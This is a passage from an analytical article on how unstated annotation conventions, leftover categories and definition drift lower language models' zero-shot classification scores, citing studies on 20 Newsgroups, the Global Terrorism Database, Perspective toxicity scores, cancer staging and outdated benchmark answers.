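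### Twenty new names

The cryptic group names cause trouble of their own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, blame the names for the dataset's neglect in recent language-model studies, and they replaced all 20. Six of the changes were:

| Original name | New name |
|---|---|
| comp.os.ms-windows.misc | Windows OS |
| comp.windows.x | X Window System |
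| misc.forsale | Classified Ads |
| sci.crypt | Cryptography |
| talk.politics.misc | General Politics |
| talk.religion.misc | General Religion |

Most of these are clear improvements. For instance, two of the original names contain "windows", but only one refers to Microsoft's product. "General Politics" is more doubtful. It sounds as if it includes guns and the Middle East, which have their own groups, whereas "misc" in a group's name means roughly "whatever the more specific groups leave out".

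Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested five open models on 500 posts with the new names. Their zero-shot prompt was just the post followed by "Label:", without a list of the 20 names or any description of the kind of label they wanted. They calculated how likely the model was to write each name next and took the most likely one as its answer.

The method for turning token probabilities into a score for each label name made a large difference. The simplest method multiplies the probabilities of a name's tokens, which penalises long names. Suppose that after a post about a rocket launch, a model gives "Electronics" a probability of 1% and "Space" 10%, but gives "& Astronomy" only 5% after "Space". The full name "Space & Astronomy" then gets 0.5% and scores below "Electronics".

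Adjusting for length fixes this but favours names that are easy to finish once begun. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore also divided each name's score by the score it gets when meaningless filler, such as "N/A", replaces the post:

score = P(name | post)^(1/n) / P(name | filler)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the name. The table shows zero-shot macro-F1 on 20 Newsgroups.

| Model | Plain product | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for length and filler |
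|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 34.1% | 17.2% | 45.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.5% | 23.1% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.7% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.1% | 26.0% | 58.0% |

The smaller Llama scored from 18.7% to 57.8% on the same posts with the same label names, depending on the scoring method. A low zero-shot score can therefore come from the method, even if the labels are good.

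With the best method, the two Llama models score about the same, although one has almost nine times as many parameters. Models of different ability also scored alike on AG News, well below 100%, but here the bare prompt is probably part of the reason. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense added five labelled posts, the smaller Llama reached 67.7% and the larger one 73.5%. Five posts can illustrate at most five of the 20 groups, so they may have helped mainly by showing what sort of label to give. A list of the group names might have helped about as much.

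Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense don't report a run with the original label names, so their scores don't show whether renaming helped. Cook and Song kept the original names and listed them in the prompt, but report accuracy only as an average over five datasets.

Comparing scores under the original and new label names would be easy, but the result would be harder to interpret. New names should help a model that can't easily interpret "sci.crypt", but they could also make memorised group names less useful. If the two effects cancelled out, renaming would appear to have no effect.

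Some label faults are plain mistakes that anyone who notices them can fix. Cook and Song counted an answer as correct only if it matched the label exactly, so they first corrected two label names in Banking77, one with a stray capital letter and one with a stray question mark. An annotation convention is harder to notice because the labels follow it consistently, and a model whose answers don't fit it looks inaccurate.

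### Jev in place of published classifiers

Šuppa and Kopčan looked for such conventions in recent research. They screened 18,201 papers from four language-technology conferences and chose 24 that presented a system for labelling, scoring or ranking texts. They then replaced each system with Jev, keeping the paper's test data and metric as far as they could. They gave Jev no labelled examples. They took its questions from the papers' prompts and annotation guidelines, and quoted the label definitions word for word.

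The data from one of the 24 papers weren't comparable, which left 46 test sets from 23 papers. Jev matched the published method on 12 of the test sets, meaning it scored higher or at most half a point lower. This share can't be generalised to the whole field, because Šuppa and Kopčan had picked 15 of the 24 papers as likely hard cases. The table shows six of the test sets, each scored out of 100 on its paper's own measure.

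| Task | Possible answers | Jev | Prompted language model in the paper | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a scientific paper | 53 | 79.0 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Whether a chatbot refused a request | 3 | 87.0 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Whether advice is safe | 2 | 78.4 | 74.4 | 96.5 |
| A tweet's stance on a given target | 3 | 60.7 | 49.9 | 81.2 |
| Order of two events in a news story | 6 | 54.3 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
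| Type of implicit hate speech | 6 | 41.9 | 58.0 | 60.0 |

Jev matched all 8 methods that had not learned from the dataset's labels, but only 4 of the 38 that had. We would expect this gap if many labels follow rules that a system can learn only from labelled examples. But a system can also learn from labelled examples how common each category is, so those rules may not explain the whole gap.

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned one main cause to each of the 34 shortfalls. The most common, on 18 test sets, was an unstated annotation convention. They attributed four to very large or obscure sets of labels and one to Jev's rounding of probabilities to two decimals. The remaining 11 had other or unclear causes.

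Their main example comes from the hate-speech set in the last row. One of its categories is "Incitement to Violence", which the annotators also used for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. A post that praises such a group and invites people to its next meeting would belong there, even if it doesn't mention violence. Jev applied the name literally and assigned the category to 85 posts, while the gold labels assign it to 150. Even if all 85 were correct, Jev would have missed 65, and its F1 for the category would be at most 0.72.

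In a similar example from the advice set, a Reddit user asks how to get around a newspaper's paywall, and a reply suggests copying the article's text into another document. The gold label is "unsafe" because the dataset counts socially inappropriate advice as unsafe, which few people would guess from the word.

The count of 18 is less reliable than these examples. A language model drafted the causes and one author reviewed them, keeping 27 of the 34, so the two judgments weren't independent. Only five of the 18 attributions are rated "high" confidence, and three are rated "low", including those for versions of Banking77 and CLINC150. The rule for assigning the cause was also generous, since it required only that the meaning of the labels depend on the dataset's guidelines, which is true of many datasets.

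### Whether stating the rule helps

If Jev loses points because it hasn't been given a convention, adding the convention to the prompt should win some of them back. Šuppa and Kopčan could test this because they had already run an automatic search for better questions, in which a language model rewrote the prompts using labelled examples. Twenty of the resulting sets of questions included conventions, in 65 sentences altogether.

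Adding these sentences to Jev's original questions raised scores by an average of 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). Both versions used calibration, a correction fitted on labelled examples that adjusts how readily the model chooses each category. The gain is real but small next to the 14.4 points that the full rewritten questions added.

The effect was also uneven. Two of the three sets of sentences for the tweets raised the score by more than 9 points. On the hate-speech test set with the label "Incitement to Violence", one set of sentences lowered the score by 0.8 points and another raised it by 2.5, but neither change was statistically significant.

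Šuppa and Kopčan also tried the reverse by deleting the sentences from the rewritten questions. Scores fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance (p = 0.092), and the drop wasn't clearly larger than when they deleted the same amount of other text.

The conventions may still matter. The small statistical model that turns Jev's answers into labels was refitted on 400 labelled examples after each deletion, so if Jev began to misread a category consistently, the model could correct for it. Some of the questions also showed Jev labelled examples, which can convey a convention without stating it.

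The low score on the news-events set is harder to explain by an unstated rule. Its annotators chose a specific order, such as "before", only if they were 80% confident that the writer meant readers to infer it, and otherwise chose "vague". Jev's original question stated this rule, but Jev scored only 54.3. Calibration alone raised the score to 60.0. Jev reached 62.4 with the fitted model and one of the rewritten questions, which dropped the 80% rule and described "vague" in a single plain sentence. Jev was given the rule but seems to have lacked information about how often the annotators chose "vague" rather than a specific order.

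### What 500 labels recovered

Labelled examples helped much more than added sentences did. Šuppa and Kopčan compared four ways of using them on 13 tasks drawn from 11 of the test sets. For each task, they measured how far each one closed the gap between Jev's zero-shot score and the published method's score.

| Use of the labels | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Calibrating Jev | 23% |
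| Rewriting Jev's questions and fitting a model to its answers | 72% |
| Training a small classifier | 59% |
| Training Qwen3.8-27B further | 97% |

Calibration used 400 labels. The other three used 500, plus between 376 and 1,000 more to choose among the candidates, so "500 labels" understates the total. With the rewritten questions, Jev's score on the hate-speech set rose from 41.9 to an average of 61.2, slightly above the published 60.0. Šuppa and Kopčan had to reconstruct that set because the original test posts weren't available, so the comparison with the published score is rough.

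They had chosen eight of the 13 tasks because the gaps were large and seemed to come from conventions, and they developed their search on those eight, including the test data. This could have inflated the result. But they selected the other five by a fixed rule after the search was finished, and the rewritten questions again closed a median of 72% of the gap on those tasks.

For most of these tasks, the texts contain enough information to predict the gold labels, and a model can learn to use it from a modest number of examples. Labelled examples wouldn't help a classifier label the note of thanks in the invented newsgroup posts unless the classifier also saw something like the author's name.

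### Categories for whatever is left over

The categories Jev got wrong included "vague" in the news-events set and "neutral" in the tweets. Annotators use such categories partly as a fallback when nothing else fits, so their boundaries depend on how readily the annotators used the other labels. Defining a category as "none of the above" doesn't specify how doubtful an annotator had to be about the other labels before choosing it.

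The correct label can also depend on which other labels are on the list. Šuppa and Kopčan included a version of CLINC150 in which half the intents are missing from the list, and requests with those intents should be labelled "fallback". For example, "how do you say fast in spanish" would normally be labelled "translate", but the correct answer is "fallback" if "translate" is missing. Jev scored 86.0 on this version, against 95.7 for the published method.

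The most extreme case is the Global Terrorism Database, which records more than 200,000 attacks since 1970 and sorts them into nine types, one of which is "Unknown". In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) gave 2,000 event descriptions from 2017 onwards to six prompted models and three that had learned from the database's labels. The table shows F1 scores for the three commercial models and for ConfliBERT, the best of the trained ones.

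| Type of attack | ConfliBERT, trained | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Armed assault | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Hijacking | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Gemini nearly matched ConfliBERT on bombings and beat it on hijackings, although the sample contained very few hijackings. It almost completely failed on "Unknown". The three open models that Meher ran locally scored little better there, between 0.12 and 0.17.

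Meher's explanation is that a model can't tell what the coders meant by "Unknown" without seeing labelled cases. The paper's main text calls the prompted runs zero-shot, but the prompt in the appendix contains five worked examples, none labelled "Unknown". The examples use the word only to describe attackers, not the type of attack. In one, "unknown assailants" set fire to a telecommunications tower, and the answer is an attack on infrastructure.

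The prompt tells the model to choose "Unknown" if a description is vague or unclear. But an invented report such as "Assailants attacked a police post near the town, killing two officers" is clear about almost everything except the method. Many readers would assume guns and choose "Armed Assault", while a coder who wanted the weapon stated would choose "Unknown". ConfliBERT also has trouble here, and put about 40% of the "Unknown" events in the full test set under "Armed Assault".

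One such category can noticeably lower an overall score. "Unknown" applies to about 11% of the events in the full test set, and ConfliBERT labels 55% of them correctly. A model that labelled none of them correctly would lose about 6 points of accuracy relative to ConfliBERT. Gemini trails ConfliBERT by 14 points, so "Unknown" could explain nearly half of the gap.

The coders' use of the category also seems to have changed, since before 2017 it applied to only about 4% of events.

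### A failing model or a faulty question

Several results suggest that the questions are at fault. Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev's questions to three competing models, from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft. All three scored below the published methods on all 17 convention test sets they ran. If Jev were just bad at reading these texts, at least one of the others should have done better on at least one test set. The models could share a weakness, though, since Cloudflare and Microsoft both built theirs on Qwen models.

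Other results suggest that the models were also at fault. The prompt included the rule for "vague" and an instruction about "Unknown", but the models applied neither as the annotators had. On the hate-speech set, an ordinary prompted language model scored 58.0 in the original paper, close to the trained method and 16 points above Jev. That model classified a different selection of posts and may have seen labelled examples, but its score makes it hard to attribute Jev's whole shortfall to the label's name.

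The blame also depends on how the model will be used. Jev's literal reading may serve a moderator looking for posts that call for violence better than the gold labels do, in which case the score of 41.9 understates the model's performance. A researcher who wants to extend the dataset needs the annotators' version of the category, so for that use the low score is accurate and the remedy is to give the model labelled examples.

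People who haven't seen the datasets could help settle the matter by answering the same prompts. Neither Šuppa and Kopčan nor Meher tried this. If these readers also put only about 85 posts under "Incitement to Violence", the problem would lie in the question. If they put close to 150 there, mostly the same posts the annotators chose, Jev would have missed something the prompt conveys.

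## Categories whose definitions changed after the labels were fixed

Since 2017, Global Terrorism Database coders have labelled a larger share of attacks "Unknown" than before. News reports may have become vaguer about the method of attack, or the coders may have started using "Unknown" for reports they would once have put under another type. Only the second explanation would be definition drift, in which the same text would now receive a different label.

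### Changed labels and changed texts

The probability of meeting a certain text with a certain label has two factors:

P(text, label) = P(text) × P(label | text)

Definition drift is a change in P(label | text), the probability that annotators give a text a particular label. New vocabulary and a changed mix of topics are changes in P(text), which is how common texts of a given kind are. In *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) give the example of COVID-19, which journalists began to cover only after the outbreak in December 2019. Those stories change the texts a classifier has to label, but they don't change the right label for a story from 2004.

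Either kind of change can make a label more or less frequent, so the rise of "Unknown" doesn't show which one happened. To find out, coders would have to recode some of the old reports.

A new category may cover an old subject. MeSH, a subject index for medical literature, gains new headings every year. *What is all this new MeSH about?* (2021) sorted fifteen years of these additions and found that only about 25% were for newly emerging concepts. Older headings had already covered the rest, so an old article on one of those subjects might get a different heading today.

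P(label | text) can also change even when the category definitions stay the same. If "sick" turns from criticism into praise, a sentence that was negative in an old film review is positive in a new one. To isolate definition drift, researchers have to keep the text and its date fixed and change only the labelling rules.

### Classifiers trained in the wrong year

Earlier research mostly measured all these changes together. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) measured how much temporal misalignment, a difference in period between a model's training and test data, lowered performance on eight tasks, each with data spanning at least five years. They trained GPT-2 on labelled texts from one period at a time, with training sets of about the same size, and compared the resulting classifiers on the same test set so that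 they wouldn't mistake a harder test year for an effect of time.

They then fitted a line to the losses, and its slope gives the average loss for each year between training and test data. The table covers six of the tasks.

| Task | Years | Average loss per year (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 2015–2020 | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 2009–2016 | 5.46 |
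| Angle a news article takes on an issue | 2009–2016 | 0.98 |
| Person, organisation or place in a tweet | 2014–2019 | 0.96 |
| Type of scientific term | 1980–2016 | 0.67 |
| Star rating of a food review | 2013–2019 | 0.26 |

A classifier trained on politicians' tweets from 2015 got an F1 of 48.4 on tweets from 2020, compared with 78.0 for one trained on 2020 tweets. This is the steepest loss, but it probably has nothing to do with changed definitions, since "Republican" and "Democrat" referred to the same two parties in both years. The president, however, was a Democrat in 2015 and a Republican in 2020, so a tweet attacking the president suggested a Republican author in 2015 and a Democratic one in 2020. The mix of labels had also reversed. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and Democratic tweets led by more than two to one in 2020.

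The loss on food reviews was too small to distinguish from zero. This is mildly reassuring about IMDB and SST-2, although film reviews may age differently and both datasets are much older than the time gaps in this study.

Classifiers trained on newer tweets also scored worse on older ones, which matters more for old benchmarks. The classifier trained on 2020 tweets scored only 45.8 on 2015 tweets, while the one trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4. Extra training on unlabelled 2015 tweets raised the 2020 classifier's score only to 47.2, so unfamiliar vocabulary was probably not the main problem.

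Luu and colleagues didn't try to separate changes in language from changes in how texts relate to labels. The yearly losses they report also can't be applied to zero-shot scores, because a zero-shot model hasn't learned the task from labels of a particular year.

### Toxicity scores that fell by a third

Toxicity datasets come closer to showing definition drift, because researchers have scored the same texts twice. RealToxicityPrompts, from 2020, contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, each cut into a prompt and a continuation. Its toxicity labels come from Perspective, an online tool that scores texts between 0 and 1, and a text counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5. The tool's makers retrain it often and don't always announce the changes.

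Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues ran the dataset through the tool again in February 2023 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

| | Published scores (2020) | New scores (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The texts were the same, so only P(label | text) can have changed. Around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. A classifier that agreed with the 2023 tool on every prompt would match nearly 90% of the 2020 labels, but it would find only about half of the prompts labelled toxic in 2020. Calling every prompt non-toxic would match 78% of the 2020 labels.

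The definition of toxicity may not have changed. The tool's makers define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. They retrain the tool to correct its weaknesses and biases, so the 2020 version may have scored many texts wrongly under that same definition. The whole scale could also have shifted downwards, which would push borderline texts below 0.5 even if the tool still ranked texts in the same order. People would have to relabel a sample of the prompts to tell these explanations apart.

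Mixing old and new scores distorts comparisons between models. HELM, a public comparison of language models, used Perspective to score the models' outputs for toxicity, but it didn't rescore older results when the tool changed. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first place is the least toxic.

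### The same records under two editions

Changes in a definition are easier to see in official manuals because each edition states its rules. In 2013, the American Psychiatric Association published new criteria for autism in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual. A US monitoring network counts autism cases by reviewing children's health and school records. Its reviewers applied both the old and the new criteria to records from 2014. The table combines results from *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years* and *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 4 Years*.

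| | Aged 8 | Aged 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Children who met at least one definition | 4,920 | 1,237 |
| Met both | 86% | 78.7% |
| Met only the old one | 9% | 18.9% |
| Met only the new one | 5% | 2.3% |

The old definition gave only about 4% more cases than the new one among the eight-year-olds, but 14% of the children in the table counted as cases under only one of the two definitions. Most of these differences cancelled out in the total. A researcher who compared only the number of items per category in an old and a new dataset could similarly miss most of the drift.

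*Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*, which covers the 2012 data, explains that the reviewers could apply both definitions of autism because the network had always recorded the specific behaviours described in each child's file. AG News has no comparable record of why each story was put in its section.

The amount of drift also depends on a transitional rule. Under the new criteria, a child with a well-established diagnosis under the old ones still counts as autistic. Of the 4,498 eight-year-olds who met the new definition, 681 did so only because of this rule. Without it, 3,817 children would have met the new definition, 18% fewer than the 4,658 who met the old one. A prompt containing only the new list of behaviours would therefore test a narrower definition than the one the reviewers used.

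Cancer staging changed much more. *Validation of the 8th edition of the American Joint Committee on Cancer* compares the stages of 12,811 young breast cancer patients under the seventh and eighth editions of a standard staging manual. The eighth edition put 42.1% of them in a lower stage and 10.7% in a higher one. A model that applied the eighth edition perfectly would score 47% against labels from the seventh.

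Relabelling old texts may not be possible after a revision like this. The older stages depend on the tumour's size and spread, while the newer ones also use biological features such as its grade and hormone receptor status. If an old report omits those features, nobody can work out the new stage from the text.

### Newer knowledge and a lower score

The two medical comparisons show how people's labels change, but neither tests a language model. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on current US cancer guidelines, using four question formats. They then tested the four resulting models on MedGUIDE, a set of clinical-decision questions whose answers follow the 2024 guidelines.

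Experts compared the MedGUIDE answers with the latest guidelines. The answers still matched for 92.2% of the liver cancer questions, but for only 43.8% of the questions on the most common type of lung cancer. The models were also tested on SEER-Bench, a newer test of cancer staging with current answers.

| Test | Before training | After training on current guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer, MedGUIDE (mostly current) | 63.1% | 66.4% to 82.1% |
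| Lung cancer, MedGUIDE (mostly outdated) | 32.7% | 23.2% to 28.7% |
| Liver cancer, SEER-Bench (current) | 63.9% | 72.3% to 80.8% |
| Lung cancer, SEER-Bench (current) | 44.8% | 53.2% to 58.4% |

All four models improved on every test except the outdated one. If the training had made them worse at answering questions in general, their liver cancer scores should have fallen too. The SEER-Bench results also suggest that they hadn't become worse at lung cancer, though that test covers only staging and so doesn't match MedGUIDE exactly. The models most likely lost points on the old lung cancer questions because they gave current answers.

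Some larger models did far better on those questions without extra training. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 82.1%. If every question that the experts judged outdated now has a different answer, a model that always gave current advice would score about 44%. Gemini must then have given the outdated answer to at least 41% of all the questions, or nearly three-quarters of the outdated ones. It may have learned the 2024 guidelines better than the new ones, or memorised the answers. Gemini also graded the test, which could have raised its own score but wouldn't explain GPT-5.4's high score.

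These questions involve changes in both medical advice and the definitions of cancer stages. The study shows that an outdated answer key can lower a better-informed model's score, but not how much of the drop comes from changed definitions.

### Factual questions with outdated answers

Gold answers to factual questions can go out of date when the world changes. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still gives China as the gold answer to which country has the most people, although India has since overtaken it. The facts changed here, not the definition of a category, but the effect on a score is the same.

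Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured the effect on five benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions, whose correct answers can change, and searched the web for the current answers in July 2025. They counted how often each of eight models gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the gold answer differed. Depending on the model and benchmark, this happened on 7.6% to 24.1% of time-sensitive questions.

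Most questions aren't time-sensitive, though, so the effect on the total score is much smaller. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Current answer marked wrong, share of time-sensitive questions | Current answer marked wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 19.9% | 0.4% |
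| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.1% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 22.1% | 2.5% |

A 4.5-point loss could easily change a model's rank, while the 0.4-point loss on TriviaQA hardly matters. TriviaQA is the oldest of the five benchmarks and loses the least, so staleness depends more on the questions than on the benchmark's age.

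Jiang and colleagues also report the share of time-sensitive questions whose gold answer is outdated: 37% for TriviaQA, 37% for TruthfulQA, 28% for SelfAware, 64% for BoolQ and 24% for Natural Questions. The BoolQ figure can't be right. BoolQ has only yes-or-no questions, so a current answer is marked wrong whenever the gold answer is outdated. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions. If 64% of the gold answers were outdated, at least 41% of its answers would have been current but marked wrong, and the reported share is only 17.1%. The BoolQ and Natural Questions figures both match another model's accuracy on the same benchmarks to two decimal places, so they may be copying errors.

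Even the more plausible figures are probably somewhat too high, because a wrong web answer can make a correct gold answer look outdated. When people checked a sample of the web answers, about one in ten was inaccurate.

BoolQ also shows that dated information in a prompt can make a model more likely to give dated answers. Each question comes with a passage from the time the dataset was made. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current answers 2.7 points more often than the gold ones, but with the passages they matched the gold answers 12.2 points more often.

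### Testing for drift by relabelling

No study has yet isolated the effect of definition drift on zero-shot text classification. Researchers could start by having people relabel a random sample of the dataset under today's rules.

Some of their labels will differ from the gold labels because of ordinary mistakes and close calls. The same people should therefore also label the sample under the old rules, without seeing the gold labels:

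drift ≈ disagreement under today's rules − disagreement under the old rules

Suppose annotators relabel 500 items, and their labels differ from the gold labels on 70 items (14%) under today's rules and on 30 (6%) under the old ones. The difference implies that about 8% of the labels have changed, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points.

Testing whether a category's definition has changed requires a copy of the original labelling rules. AG News has none, so a disagreement between new and original labels could come from a changed definition or from a convention that nobody wrote down. Annotators also need to know when each text was written. Luu and colleagues warn that labels can be anachronistic if people add them long after the texts were written.

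### Testing for drift with a dated definition

The second method is to run the model twice on the same texts, once with the old definition in the prompt and once with the current one. If definition drift is lowering the score, the model should match more of the old gold labels when it gets the old definition. In the invented dataset of 1,000 items, the score should rise from 87.8% to 95%, because the model would match the old labels on 76 of the 80 changed items instead of 4.

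That works only if the model follows the definition it is given. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* with a swapped-label test of Mistral-7B on the three political datasets that Halterman and Keith used.

| Texts | Answer fits the definition in the prompt | Answer fits the original definition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
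| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

If a model followed the old definition on only one in eight of the changed items, the gain in the invented example would shrink from 7.2 points to 0.9. Training on the original labels doesn't solve the problem. When Mishra and colleagues trained two models this way, the models followed the original definitions more often, by 5 to 29 points, but didn't reliably follow the swapped definitions more often.

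A real revision is usually easier for a model to follow, because it moves a category's boundary but leaves the name roughly appropriate. Mishra and colleagues note that they didn't test revisions of this kind. Researchers can check beforehand whether a model can use a definition at all. In one of Halterman and Keith's tests, the model has to classify a definition copied from the codebook, and the researchers check whether it returns the matching label.

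The prompt must contain the old definition, not just the name of the edition. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data*, prompted GPT-3.5 to apply the seventh edition of the cancer staging manual to 774 lung cancer reports. It often extracted a tumour's size correctly but applied the wrong rule, as when it put a 10 cm tumour in category T2, although that edition puts tumours over 7 cm in T3. Newer models may recall the manual better, but a test of drift shouldn't depend on that recall.

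Prompt changes that should make no difference can also hide the effect of a changed definition. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested four open models on news reports of political events. Reversing the order of the codebook entries changed 21.2% of the answers on a sample of 312 reports, although every definition stayed the same. If a new definition changes the correct label for 8% of items, counting changed answers won't reveal it. Researchers could average the results over several orders and look separately at the items whose correct label differs between the two definitions.

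The two definitions should be equally detailed too. In the same study, the average macro-F1 rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633 with a detailed codebook, although the categories stayed the same. An old definition might therefore score higher than a current one just because it is more detailed. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) builds definitions for zero-shot prompts from a common base, adding elements such as implicit hate speech or an exception for some offensive content. Researchers could use the same approach to control for detail, changing only the part of a definition that was revised.

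Comparing an old category scheme with a newer, different one doesn't isolate the effect of the scheme's age either. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Reporting and Data Systems Categorization* reports that GPT-4 and Claude 2 did better with a 2018 scheme for liver scans than with a 2022 scheme for lung scans. The models' training data may have covered the older scheme better, but liver scans may also have been easier to classify.

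A model that has memorised the old gold labels could match them whichever definition it receives, which would hide the drift. Researchers can guard against this by scoring the answers from each definition against both the old labels and the relabelled sample. If the model follows the definitions, the answers from each definition should match that definition's labels better than the other answers do. The autism network's records already have labels under two editions of the manual, so researchers with access to them could run this test without relabelling.
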